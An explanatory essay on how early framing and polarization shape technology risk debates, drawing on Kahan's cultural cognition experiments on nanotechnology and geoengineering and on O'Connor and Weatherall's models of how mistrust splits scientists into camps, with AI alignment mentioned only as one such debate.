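# Early Framing and Polarization in Technology Risk Debates: Recombinant DNA, GM Crops, Nanotechnology, Geoengineering and AI Alignment

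## What are frames and camps, and how can a safety outcome be measured?

Technology risk debates are arguments among scientists, companies, governments and the public about what harm a new technology might do and how to prevent it. Recombinant DNA, genetically modified (GM) crops, nanotechnology and geoengineering have each prompted one since the 1970s. People who work on artificial intelligence now have similar arguments, mainly about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A common worry is that such a debate goes badly for safety if its participants divide into opposing sides early. Testing this hypothesis requires defining "sides", "early" and "badly" before looking at any case.

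Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists join genetic material from different species. *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* (Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2009) recounts that scientists themselves soon worried that someone might create more virulent organisms, by accident or on purpose. GM crops are plants whose genes breeders have altered directly in the laboratory, for instance to resist insects or tolerate a weedkiller. Opponents feared that eating them would harm people's health and that the new genes would spread to other plants.

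Nanotechnology is making materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre, where familiar substances can have new properties. Some people feared that particles this small would be toxic even when larger grains of the same chemical were not. There was also a fear that tiny machines would copy themselves without limit. Geoengineering, or climate engineering, is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Critics feared physical side effects. They also feared that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken the will to cut greenhouse-gas emissions, a worry they call moral hazard.

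All these fears concern hazards, which are things that can cause harm. Risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, so a deadly virus in a secure freezer is a serious hazard but a small risk.

### Frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that determines which questions, evidence and people count as relevant. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame includes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a recommended remedy, though many frames include only some of these. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because people can hardly weigh a rival interpretation they have never encountered.

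Entman illustrates the point with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain one. When a second group was told that 400 people would die under that same programme, 22 percent chose it. Both groups had all the numbers they needed, so the experiment isolates the effect of wording. In a dispute over a technology, the frame can also influence which numbers people collect.

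Suppose a university laboratory engineers a bacterium to digest plastic waste. If the first news stories present it as a laboratory accident risk, the pressing questions are whether it can escape its tank and live in soil or seawater. The relevant experts are microbiologists and safety officers, the evidence needed is a survival trial, and the remedy is a better seal or a strain that dies outdoors. If the first stories instead focus on who controls the bacterium, attention goes to the patent, the company that buys the licence, and downstream countries that never agreed to have it in their rivers. Lawyers, economists and mayors then count as experts, and the remedy might be public ownership or a treaty. Even if neither version contains a false statement, readers of the first may never consider what happens if the owner releases the bacterium on purpose, and readers of the second may never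 consider whether it can survive a winter.

People can share a frame and still take opposite sides. In *Let's (not) talk about synthetic biology*, Bauer and Bogner (2020) analysed ten public and expert events on synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and systems. Within the risk frame, they found both the view that the dangers could be controlled and the view that they could not. Within the economic frame, they found complaints about monopoly and patents on life alongside hopes for an open, do-it-yourself biology. They argue that a shared frame gives opponents a common subject to argue about but also confines dissenters to that subject.

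A change of frame can also change what risk analysts estimate. Stern and colleagues describe a proposed soil decontamination plant in Chester, Pennsylvania, a declining industrial city that already had several sources of toxic exposure. The original plan was to estimate how much the plant would add to residents' health risks. Community representatives objected that it was unfair to add another source to such a city, and even an accurate estimate of the added risk would not have addressed that objection. Analysts ended up estimating cumulative risk across the city and the surrounding area.

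More data may not settle disputes like this. Rein and Schon (1991), in *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, described stubborn policy controversies as "relatively immune to resolution by reference to evidence", because the participants construct the problem from a mix of facts, values, theories and interests. An election or a bargain may quiet such a controversy for a time. Ten years of trials in which the bacterium died outdoors would reassure people who feared its escape, but would not address a mayor's objection to the patent.

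### Disagreement, polarization and camps

Polarization is a lasting division of a group into sides whose beliefs do not converge as evidence accumulates, whereas in an ordinary disagreement new evidence can bring people closer. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses the word in nearly this sense, for subgroups that keep stable, opposing beliefs even though they keep discussing the issue.

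Other writers use "polarization" to mean different things. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses, including the distance between the two most extreme opinions, the distance between the average views of two groups, and the degree of agreement within each group. Any one of these can increase while another stays the same. For example, if two professors on opposite sides adopt more extreme positions and nobody follows them, the extremes have moved apart but the field has not divided.

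Hostility is also distinct from disagreement. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The origins and consequences of affective polarization in the United States*, describe Americans who increasingly dislike and distrust supporters of the other party, a pattern political scientists call affective polarization. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, quotes the 2019 paper's conclusion that affective polarization does not require extreme opinions on the issues. Conversely, two toxicologists can hold fixed and opposite views of a chemical for twenty years and remain friends.

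A camp is a group that takes positions on several separable questions as a package and distrusts the other side's evidence. The idea comes from what Weatherall and O'Connor call epistemic factions. They point out that Americans who dismiss climate science also tend to think widespread gun ownership poses few risks, although neither belief is a reason for the other. For the plastic-eating bacterium, the separable questions might be whether it survives in seawater, whether the patent is fair and whether the regulator is honest. If a person's answer to one reliably predicts their answers to the other two, and each side dismisses the other's trials, the debate has camps. Correlated answers alone would not show this, because one belief can be a good reason for another, as when someone wants stricter rules because they believe the bacterium thrives in the sea.

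It also matters which group is divided. Bramson and colleagues report an argument that attention to American politicians obscured a less divided public. Republicans in Congress voted with their party about 65 percent of the time between 1969 and 1976 and 90 percent between 2001 and 2004, while on most issues, differences in public opinion by age, sex, education, region or religion had not grown. Experts can also disagree among themselves. Rejeski, in *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, cites survey work in which university scientists developing nanomaterials tended to see no new or substantial risks, while scientists further downstream often saw such risks. A split among experts most directly affects which hazards get studied and whose results other researchers believe. A split among the public, which experiments on risk opinion usually study, affects sales and votes, and a split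 between parties affects legislation.

### What "early" can mean

The historian of science David Collingridge argued that society cannot control a technology well early on, because nobody yet knows enough about its effects, or later, because too many people have an interest in keeping it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts this tension but rejects the conclusion that control is hopeless, citing decades of success with pollution and aviation safety. Collingridge's "early" combines three different moments: before anyone has studied the hazards, before the technology is on sale, and before rules exist.

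These can lie decades apart. Rejeski counts ten to twelve years between invention and market for nanotechnology, then a second lag before anyone understood the risks and a third before governments acted on them. He cites an estimate that thorough testing of 190 nanomaterials already in production would take between 34 and 53 years. An industrial hygienist warned in 1992 that carbon nanotubes, which are very thin and strong carbon fibres, might endanger workers, but American regulators did not act for more than fifteen years. Meanwhile, the number of products that manufacturers identified as nanotechnology rose from around 50 in 2005 to over 1,000 in August 2009. A dispute that began in 2007 would therefore have come late relative to the market but early relative to regulation. The study of hazards is the most useful reference point for testing the claim that early camps harm safety, because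 a split that precedes the evidence is the most likely to affect what evidence people gather.

### Five measures of a safety outcome

A safety outcome is the state in which a debate leaves the world on five measures.

| Measure | What it asks | A poor result for the plastic-eating bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Whom or what did the technology, or the response to it, injure? | It rots water pipes in three cities |
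| Hazards learned about | Did anyone find out whether and how it causes harm? | Survival trials stop after one season |
| Fit of the rules to the hazard | Do the rules catch dangerous uses and spare harmless ones? | Rules bind university tanks and exempt factories |
| Questions left unasked | Which plausible dangers did nobody take up? | Deliberate release never reaches the agenda |
| Benefits lost | What good did delay or prohibition prevent? | Plastic piles up although the strain is safe |

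The first measure is the most obvious, but it is a poor one on its own. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that a low body count does not prove good management, particularly where the danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a technology has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster each year under careless management, and one in ten thousand under careful management. The chance of forty years without a disaster is then about 96 percent with careless management and 99.6 percent with careful management. Someone who began with even odds on whether the managers were careful should, after forty such years, raise the probability only to about 51 percent. If the hazard was negligible from the start, the absence of disasters is no evidence either way about the managers. The article allows for a similar uncertainty about recombinant DNA, where the precautions may have worked or people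 may simply have been lucky.

This is why the other four measures are needed. Rules can miss a hazard for mundane reasons. Stern and colleagues note, for example, that American laws exempting substances made in small quantities cannot effectively regulate nanotechnology. They also observe that the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA considered only the accidental creation of dangerous organisms, not deliberate misuse. As examples of lost benefits, they cite GM foods and radioactive waste disposal, where opposition has sometimes blocked technologies that most experts thought manageable. The measures can conflict, since a total ban may prevent all harm but forfeit every benefit, and the last two depend on guesses about what would otherwise have happened. Scoring real cases therefore involves judgment.

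### Two rival hypotheses

The hypothesis that early camps harm safety rests mainly on how camps may affect hazard research, the studies designed to find out whether and how a technology causes harm. Once camps exist, a finding of harm helps one of them, so members of the other have a reason to doubt it, and scientists who want to avoid controversy have a reason to study something else. More research may not help either, since *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) argued that science gives each party its own body of legitimate facts. Stern and colleagues draw from recombinant DNA the lesson that risks are easier to discuss before positions harden. That lesson is inferred from a single episode, but it implies that debates that split before anyone had studied the hazards should show less hazard research, worse-fitting rules and more unasked questions than comparable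 debates that split later or never.

The rival hypothesis is that conflict exposes hidden hazards. Developers have motives to overlook them. After a 1998 article in *Science* raised the possibility that nanotubes might be the next asbestos, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley was among those who played down the concern. Rejeski quotes a later account that Smalley did not want to undermine support for a young field. Opponents have a motive to look for hazards, and they sometimes know things that the experts do not. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, scientists told sheep farmers in Cumbria, England, to protect their flocks from radioactive grass by keeping them out of the valleys, but the farmers knew that the pastures had no fences.

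The Cumbrian case is good evidence for listening to critics but weaker evidence for the value of camps, because the farmers corrected one practical mistake and did not need a package of positions to do it. Both hypotheses could be partly right. Conflict may be useful while people argue over particular claims and damaging once they stop believing anything the other side reports.

Camps and poor outcomes might also appear together without either causing the other. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists GM organisms, nanotechnology, climate engineering and artificial intelligence among the vague labels that cover many different activities. It suggests that debates about such broad categories tend to polarize and that rules written for a whole category tend to miss their target. A vague label could therefore produce both camps and poor outcomes. Early recombinant DNA work, by contrast,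 had the advantages of a small, closely connected group of researchers and public funders who could attach conditions to their grants. A truly dangerous technology may also divide people sooner because of the danger. Counting good and bad outcomes across four cases cannot separate these explanations. The order of events within each case is better evidence, especially whether hazard studies slowed after camps formed and whether the people who dropped or ignored those studies gave the dispute as their reason.

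## Why do members of the public divide over the same information about a new technology?

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested two hypotheses about how people respond to information about a new technology. The first, called the familiarity hypothesis, is that support grows as awareness spreads. Several researchers had predicted this for nanotechnology because opinion polls showed that the people who had heard most about it liked it best. The second is that balanced information pushes people with different values apart. In the study's December 2006 survey of a national sample of Americans, 53 percent had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and another 28 percent had heard just a little, so most were unlikely to have taken sides already.

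### How cultural cognition works

Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own social group. Suppose a shopkeeper who resents government inspectors and a union organiser who distrusts large companies both read that a company's plastic-eating bacterium might survive in the sea. Neither can check the microbiology, but each has an immediate feeling about the story because it resembles older ones about factories, pollution and regulation. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that about 90 percent of respondents to the 2006 survey had an opinion on whether nanotechnology's risks outweighed its benefits, although few knew much about it.

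That feeling then affects which claims seem believable. People find it easier to believe that conduct they admire is good for society than that it does harm. If the bacterium is dangerous, the government has a reason to restrict a business. The organiser already favours such restrictions, while the shopkeeper would rather not accept them.

People also have a social motive to side with their group. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues point out in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* that one citizen's belief about climate change, right or wrong, doesn't meaningfully affect that citizen's own exposure to it, while taking the wrong side among friends and coworkers can harm those relationships. They add that reflective, analytical people often divide more because they are better at finding evidence that suits their group.

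Finally, both readers look for an expert to trust, and they tend to choose one who seems to share their values. That expert probably already holds the view the reader finds appealing, so the shopkeeper and the organiser reach opposite conclusions, each with an expert's support.

Researchers measure these values on two scales derived from Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's 1982 cultural theory of risk. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Hierarchs want authority and rewards to depend on rank and role. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes egalitarians as denying that sex, age or family connections should decide who gets goods and offices. The second scale runs from individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without interference, to communitarianism, the view that society should look after its members even if this somewhat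 limits individual choice.

In the 2006 study, the first scale had 12 statements and the second had 18. Typical statements concern whether the women's rights movement has gone too far and whether government regulation wastes everyone's time. Researchers split each scale near its middle to get four types of people, so two people with nearly the same score can be classed as a hierarch and an egalitarian. The theory predicts that hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss claims of technological risk and that egalitarian communitarians tend to accept them.

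### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan and colleagues ran their experiment online between 14 and 28 December 2006. About 1,500 people read only a brief, neutral description of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the same description plus two more paragraphs in random order. One listed possible benefits, such as food containers that kill bacteria, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. In the other, they read that some nanomaterials might harm people who breathe them in or damage the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy.

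All participants then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether the difference would be large or slight. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, with higher scores for answers that favored the benefits. They compared separate groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading something may change their answer simply to appear open-minded.

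The average was almost identical in the two groups, 2.66 without the paragraphs and 2.65 with them, but people with different values differed more from each other when they had read the paragraphs.

| Type of respondent | No information | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
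| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the shifts are small. A difference of 0.16 is equivalent to about one person in six choosing the next answer on the scale. The information group had some 350 people, so each of the four types had fewer than 90 members on average. The significance tests were also one-tailed, which means they counted only differences in the predicted direction. A result that just passes at the usual 5 percent level on a one-tailed test would pass only at 10 percent on an ordinary two-tailed test. The contrast between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians was significant at 5 percent, but the simpler contrast between all hierarchs and all egalitarians was significant only at 10 percent.

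Individualism seems to have mattered more than hierarchy, since hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians both averaged 0.16 lower with the paragraphs. The racial gap widened more than the gap on either value scale did. Black respondents averaged 2.32 without the paragraphs and 2.02 with them, while white respondents averaged 2.67 without them and 2.76 with them. Republicans and Democrats did not diverge significantly.

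Kahan (2010) later wrote in *Fixing the Communications Failure* that people who received the balanced information "immediately splintered into highly polarized factions", but that description is far too strong for these numbers.

The results weighed against the familiarity hypothesis. Among people who had read no extra information, 81 percent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, and 17 percent thought the reverse. Among those unfamiliar with it, the figures were 47 and 40 percent. But the familiar group also worried less about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, nuclear power, GM food and pornography. Reading about carbon nanotubes could not plausibly reduce someone's fear of mad cow disease, so something else probably explains both their familiarity with nanotechnology and their lower level of worry. Familiar respondents were more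 often men, better educated and more individualistic. When people who had known little about nanotechnology read the two paragraphs, their average view did not become more favourable.

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the version published in a scientific journal, reported no support for the familiarity hypothesis. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a short, fair summary wins people over. But reading two paragraphs is a weak substitute for living with a technology for years, so the experiment doesn't show what longer familiarity might do.

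The participants also may not have disagreed about facts, since they had to weigh benefits against risks. Two people could agree on how likely a hidden monitoring device is and how much cheaper energy would become, then answer differently because one cares more about privacy. Kahan and Rejeski accept that people naturally put different values on the benefits and on avoiding the risks. The result is therefore better evidence that values affect people's overall verdicts than that values distort their reading of the evidence.

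### Who makes the argument, and what people read first

Kahan and Rejeski describe a second experiment that the same research group ran between June and August 2007. About 800 people took part in its first stage, and half of them read two opposing arguments, one for halting commercial development until researchers had studied the risks and the other for continuing development in the meantime. On a six-point scale, where higher numbers meant more worry, individualists averaged 3.66 without the arguments and 3.57 with them, while communitarians averaged 3.63 and 3.76. The split between individualists and communitarians recurred, but the one between hierarchs and egalitarians did not recur to a statistically significant degree.

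Part of this gap may come from the questions. Four of the seven statements in the worry scale were about whether development should wait for safety studies, and the individualism scale contains statements against government regulation. Someone who dislikes regulation would score as an individualist and as unworried without holding any particular belief about nanoparticles. This overlap cannot explain the whole gap, because the two groups answered almost identically when they had read no arguments. That result suggests people may have learned from the arguments that nanotechnology was a dispute about regulation, on which they already had views.

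In the second stage, another 800 people read the same arguments, this time attributed to fictional university experts. Each expert had a photograph and a list of invented books, with titles such as *The War on American Manhood* or *People Before Profit!*, and the researchers had checked beforehand which values other people attributed to each expert. When an egalitarian expert argued for a halt and a hierarchical one for development, hierarchs and egalitarians were more divided than they had been without experts. When the experts swapped sides, egalitarians became more favourable than hierarchs. When people were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the division almost disappeared.

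Kahan reports a similar experiment on whether American schoolgirls should be required to get the vaccine against human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer. Division again disappeared when a hierarchical expert supported the requirement and an egalitarian expert opposed it.

These effects are larger than those of two paragraphs of information, and they bear more directly on how camps could form early. If the first well-known critics of a technology all seem to come from one side of politics, people can learn which side they are supposed to be on before they learn anything about the hazard. The researchers concede that the complete reversal is unlikely outside the laboratory, because real experts seldom all argue against the leanings of their own side. A mixed set of experts is more realistic.

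Headlines can also affect how people read the facts beneath them. In April 2008 the group gave 1,600 Americans a fictitious newspaper story about nanotechnology. Every version had the same box of balanced information on risks and benefits, but a different headline and different first and last paragraphs. One version emphasised consumer goods and another emphasised government monitoring of industrial pollution. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists, especially white men, to find the consumer goods version congenial and the pollution version threatening, and egalitarian communitarians to react the opposite way.

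Half of this happened. Among white male hierarchical individualists, 49 percent agreed that the risks of nanotechnology were likely to be large after reading the consumer story, and 62 percent after the pollution story. The figures for egalitarian communitarians barely differed, at 60 and 59 percent. The restriction to white men also matters. On the study's combined six-point scale of risk relative to benefit, the 79 white male hierarchical individualists who read the consumer story averaged 2.74, against 3.03 for egalitarian communitarians. All 148 hierarchical individualists who read it averaged 3.00, almost the same as the egalitarian communitarians.

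Two further versions did not work as the researchers had predicted. They had hoped that a story about companies making money by cleaning up the environment would reassure both groups, but it left them about as divided as the consumer story had. A story about detecting chemical and biological weapons worried readers most. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that mentioning arsenic in one story and weapons in the other made readers anxious, and that this anxiety spread to nanotechnology. A first frame can therefore influence how people judge the same facts, but specialists in framing could not reliably predict how.

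### A different remedy for climate change

If people reject evidence because they dislike what would follow from it, proposing a different remedy might make the evidence easier to accept. The group had already found signs of this. Individualists who read that nuclear power could help solve global warming were more willing to credit climate science than those who read that the answer was stricter pollution rules.

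In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested the same idea with geoengineering, on 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Each person first read one of three news stories. In the first, scientists called for tighter emissions limits. In the second, they called for investment in geoengineering. The control group's story was about making property developers pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read an article, which the researchers had assembled from real climate papers, saying that carbon dioxide would stay in the air longer than scientists had thought and that planned emissions limits would not prevent severe harm.

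Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed less about whether the climate study was sound if they had read about geoengineering than if they had read about emissions limits. In an earlier draft, Kahan and colleagues report that hierarchical individualists rated the study's validity 0.17 higher on their scale after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. Roughly half of the convergence therefore came from egalitarian communitarians being more sceptical of real climate findings. Kahan and colleagues reply that their aim was open-minded discussion rather than agreement with any conclusion, but the result is awkward for anyone who hopes that less division will mean more accurate beliefs.

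The comparison with the control group, who read about traffic lights, is also less encouraging. People who read about geoengineering were about as divided as the control group, while the call for tighter limits increased division, at least among Americans. Kahan and colleagues reasonably answer that real life has no control group, because people usually hear about climate science together with some proposal for what to do. But the gap between the two groups over how dangerous climate change is did not vary significantly with the story they had read. General concern about climate change was slightly higher after the geoengineering story than after the traffic-light one, which is some evidence against the moral hazard worry.

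Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering story did not reflect what scientists think. In the story, scientists recommended geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits, but the researchers described it in their summary as a supplement to cutting emissions. If few scientists would endorse the story, a communicator could not honestly use it, even if it reduced polarization.

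### From a survey to a lasting division

None of these experiments followed its participants to see whether the differences lasted. Polarization takes months or years to observe, and a person who reads two paragraphs in a ten-minute survey may soon forget them. The effect could therefore be weaker outside the laboratory, or it could be stronger, because people choose their own news and hear the same side repeatedly. Kahan himself warns in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that researchers often measure things that do not match what drives real conflicts over risk. A survey answer may express loyalty to a group as much as a belief about the world.

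Researchers have begun to apply the older cultural theory to AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses a national survey by the Pew Research Center to group American adults by how they see AI's risks and benefits, and compares the groups' views on speeding, drunk driving and the dangers to cyclists. This can show whether people who worry about AI also tend to worry about the roads, as the cultural theory would predict. It cannot test whether learning about AI divides people, because the survey gave respondents no new information.

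The most serious difficulty for cultural cognition as an explanation of early division is that most technologies never divide the public. Kahan and colleagues make this point themselves, citing power lines, the side effects of antibiotics and the fear that mobile phones cause tumours as risks that did not become cultural quarrels. The same hierarchs and egalitarians live with all of these, so their values alone cannot explain why nuclear power divided them and mobile phones did not. The experiments suggest that the difference may depend on which experts people first see on each side and which use of the technology they first hear about. Neither factor has yet made division easy to predict. In 2009, Kahan and Rejeski thought nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM crops, but it never became a public quarrel on that scale.

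## How can researchers who share their data still end up in opposing camps?

Most people who take sides over a new technology cannot check the evidence themselves, so cultural cognition can easily shape their views. Researchers, however, can read each other's methods and repeat each other's trials. If they share their data and want the same outcome, their disagreements ought to shrink.

Physicians who can read the same studies of Lyme disease still disagree about how to treat it. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified the tick-borne illness in the mid-1970s, and antibiotics often helped patients dramatically. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, recount that Steere began to worry in the early 1990s that doctors were diagnosing Lyme too freely and prescribing unnecessary, harmful courses of antibiotics. Angry patients sent him death threats. Some physicians believe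 that the infection can survive a short course of treatment, and they cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive antibiotics. Most physicians attribute the lingering symptoms to earlier damage or to other illnesses, and they cite randomised trials in which long courses brought no benefit. Both groups want patients to recover, but the majority dismisses the minority as quacks and is in turn suspected of serving industry.

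The philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall built a computer model to test whether distrust alone could divide honest people who share their data and goals into opposing camps.

### How the model works

Imagine a group of doctors choosing between two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time and that treatment B, which is new, is either slightly better or slightly worse. In fact, B is better. Each doctor starts with a random credence between 0 and 1, which is the probability she assigns to B being better. In every round, she gives a fixed number of patients the treatment she currently prefers and reports the results to everyone. Doctors whose credence is below 0.5 use A, whose success rate is already known, so all the new evidence about B comes from doctors who already favour it.

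If the doctors trusted every report, they would revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall instead use Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for evidence that may not be genuine. Suppose Ian reports a result, E, to Jill. If H is the hypothesis that B is better, Jill's new credence in H is:

P_f(H) = P_i(H|E) · P_f(E) + P_i(H|not E) · P_f(not E)

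The subscript i marks Jill's credences before the report and f marks those after it. P_i(H|E) is the credence she would have in H if she were certain that E had happened, and P_i(H|not E) is the credence she would have if she were certain it had not. P_f(E) is how strongly she believes Ian's report, and P_f(not E) is 1 minus that number. Her new credence in H is the average of the two conditional credences, weighted by P_f(E) and P_f(not E).

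How strongly she believes him depends on how far apart they are:

P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) · (1 − P_i(E))

Here d is the difference between their credences in H, and m sets how quickly trust falls as that difference grows. P_i(E) is the probability Jill gave to the result before Ian reported it, and min(1, d·m) is the smaller of 1 and d·m. If Ian and Jill agree exactly, d is 0 and she believes him completely. Once d·m reaches 1, P_f(E) equals P_i(E), so she ignores his report. Together, the two formulas mean that Jill's credence in H moves a fraction 1 − min(1, d·m) of the distance it would have moved with full trust.

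For example, suppose B succeeds either 60 or 40 percent of the time, m is 2, and Ian, whose credence is 0.9, reports a single success. Starting at 0.5, Jill would move to 0.60 if she fully trusted his report. But their credences differ by d = 0.4, so d·m is 0.8 and she moves only a fifth of that distance, to 0.52. If she starts at 0.3, d·m is 1.2 and she does not move at all.

| Jill's credence before | Distance from Ian (d) | P_i(E) | P_f(E) | Jill's credence after | With full trust |
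|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

O'Connor and Weatherall think this way of judging people is defensible, though they do not claim it is strictly rational. Jill cannot observe Ian's reliability directly, and from her point of view, someone who keeps reaching the wrong conclusions is probably doing something wrong.

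Under this rule, the order of the reports matters. Jill, at 0.3, ignores Ian, but she would have learned a little from him if colleagues with views closer to hers had first reported enough successes to bring her to 0.45. This is a defect in the rule as an ideal, because careful reasoners should reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in. It is plausible as a description of people, though, and it suggests one way the early part of a debate could matter. A researcher who first hears about a hazard from close colleagues may remain open to later evidence from more alarmed people.

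### How often the group divides

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents. They varied B's success rate from 50.1 to 80 percent, the number of trials per round from 1 to 100, and m, the strength of mistrust, from 0 to 3. Every agent always saw every result, so a lack of information could not have split them into camps. When m was 0, every group reached a consensus, usually that B was better but sometimes that A was. When m was above 0, 50 percent of the simulations across all settings ended in polarization, 40 percent in a true consensus and 10 percent in a false one.

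The two philosophers warn that these percentages depend on the settings they chose, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real fields divide. A simulation also counted as polarized even if only one agent held out against all the others.

A lasting division requires m to be above 1. The agents who favour B keep testing it and become almost certain, while sceptics ignore anyone whose credence differs from theirs by 1/m or more. When m is 2, that distance is 0.5, and sceptics with a credence below about 0.49 cannot learn from the convinced agents. When m is 1.1, only sceptics below about 0.08 ignore them. When m is exactly 1, sceptics would ignore the convinced agents only if both sides were totally certain. Some influence always remains, so the group eventually agrees, although in the simulations this took two or three times as long on average as it did without mistrust.

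Other trust formulas gave similar results, provided that trust fell to zero beyond some distance. An important question in applying the model to a real field is therefore whether opponents discount one another's studies or ignore them completely. The difference may be hard to see, because very weak influence can take so long to produce agreement that the division looks permanent.

The gap can widen even while everyone is moving towards the truth. In one example, an agent whose confidence in B is 0.6 gets seven successes in ten trials and rises to 0.88. An agent at 0.3 sees the same data but discounts it and rises only to 0.45, so the gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.43. With m at 2, the sceptic will respond to the next report only about a seventh as much as she would with full trust.

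As m rises, a larger share of agents also end up with the false belief, on average, because the sceptics ignore the only people producing useful evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version in which agents treat a distant colleague's report as a reason to believe the opposite. In the worked example, Ian's success would then lower Jill's belief from 0.30 to 0.28. This version produced slightly more polarization and usually more false beliefs.

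Something similar could happen with hazard research. Scientists who think a hazard is unlikely have little reason to look for it, so most of the evidence may come from colleagues who already suspect it, the ones they trust least. But the accuracy result assumes that everyone reports honestly. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking, and doctors who discounted its reports were better off. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one biased agent tests only the worse option and gets inflated results. The other agents do better when they can learn to discount that agent's results.

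It might therefore be safer to distrust sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's, whatever those sources conclude. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers to review the evidence. In the model, a reviewer at 0.5 could still influence both Jill at 0.3 and Ian at 0.9, even though Ian is too far from Jill to influence her directly.

Distrust is one possible cause of such splits, and different starting beliefs are another. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes work by Nielsen and Stewart in which agents who start with different beliefs can diverge even when they reason perfectly and see the same evidence.

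### How unrelated beliefs become a package

Weatherall and O'Connor built a companion model to see how a division over one question could grow into camps. Each agent faced two unrelated problems of the same kind, and trust between agents depended on their credences on both. An agent's two credences form a point in a unit square, and d is the straight-line distance between two agents' points. The greatest possible distance is the diagonal, about 1.41, so lasting division becomes possible once m exceeds about 0.71.

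In one version, half the agents began certain that the first hypothesis was true and the other half certain that it was false. This could represent a field that has already split over vaccines when GM crops appear. Two agents from opposite halves are always at least 1 apart, so when m is 1 or more they learn nothing from each other about the second problem, even if they agree on it. When the agents also split over the second problem, their beliefs about the two problems were more strongly correlated than if trust had depended on each problem separately.

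It was random which half took which side of the new question. The first belief could equally stand for a political party or another identity, so a package of beliefs need not reflect any underlying ideology. Packages also formed when agents began with random views on two or three problems. When mistrust was very high, the agents who had started out divided split into four camps, one for each combination of answers, and their answers became less correlated.

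Weatherall and O'Connor claim only to show that this can happen, and they accept that shared values or interests may explain many real packages of beliefs. The result also depends on how agents combine their disagreements across topics. If people instead judged a colleague by the topic on which they agreed most, each added topic would give them another chance to agree. Two toxicologists who quarrel about patents might then still believe each other's survival trials of the plastic-eating bacterium.

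In the companion model, true beliefs generally became rarer as mistrust increased, mainly because the camp that was wrong grew larger in divided groups. The one exception was in the version with an existing split, where mistrust too weak to divide the group permanently slightly increased the share of true beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor think this happened because slower learning kept agents from settling too soon on the wrong answer.

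### When disagreement helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman had already found this benefit in models without mistrust. A few unlucky trials can make B look worse than A. If everyone hears about them at once, everyone may switch to A, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman compared groups whose members all saw each other's results to groups arranged in a ring, where each agent heard only from two neighbours. The rings learned more slowly but were more likely to settle on the better option, because some agents kept testing it after others had given up. Stubborn initial beliefs could have the same effect. In these models, diversity helps when it lasts long enough for a fair test and then gives way to agreement.

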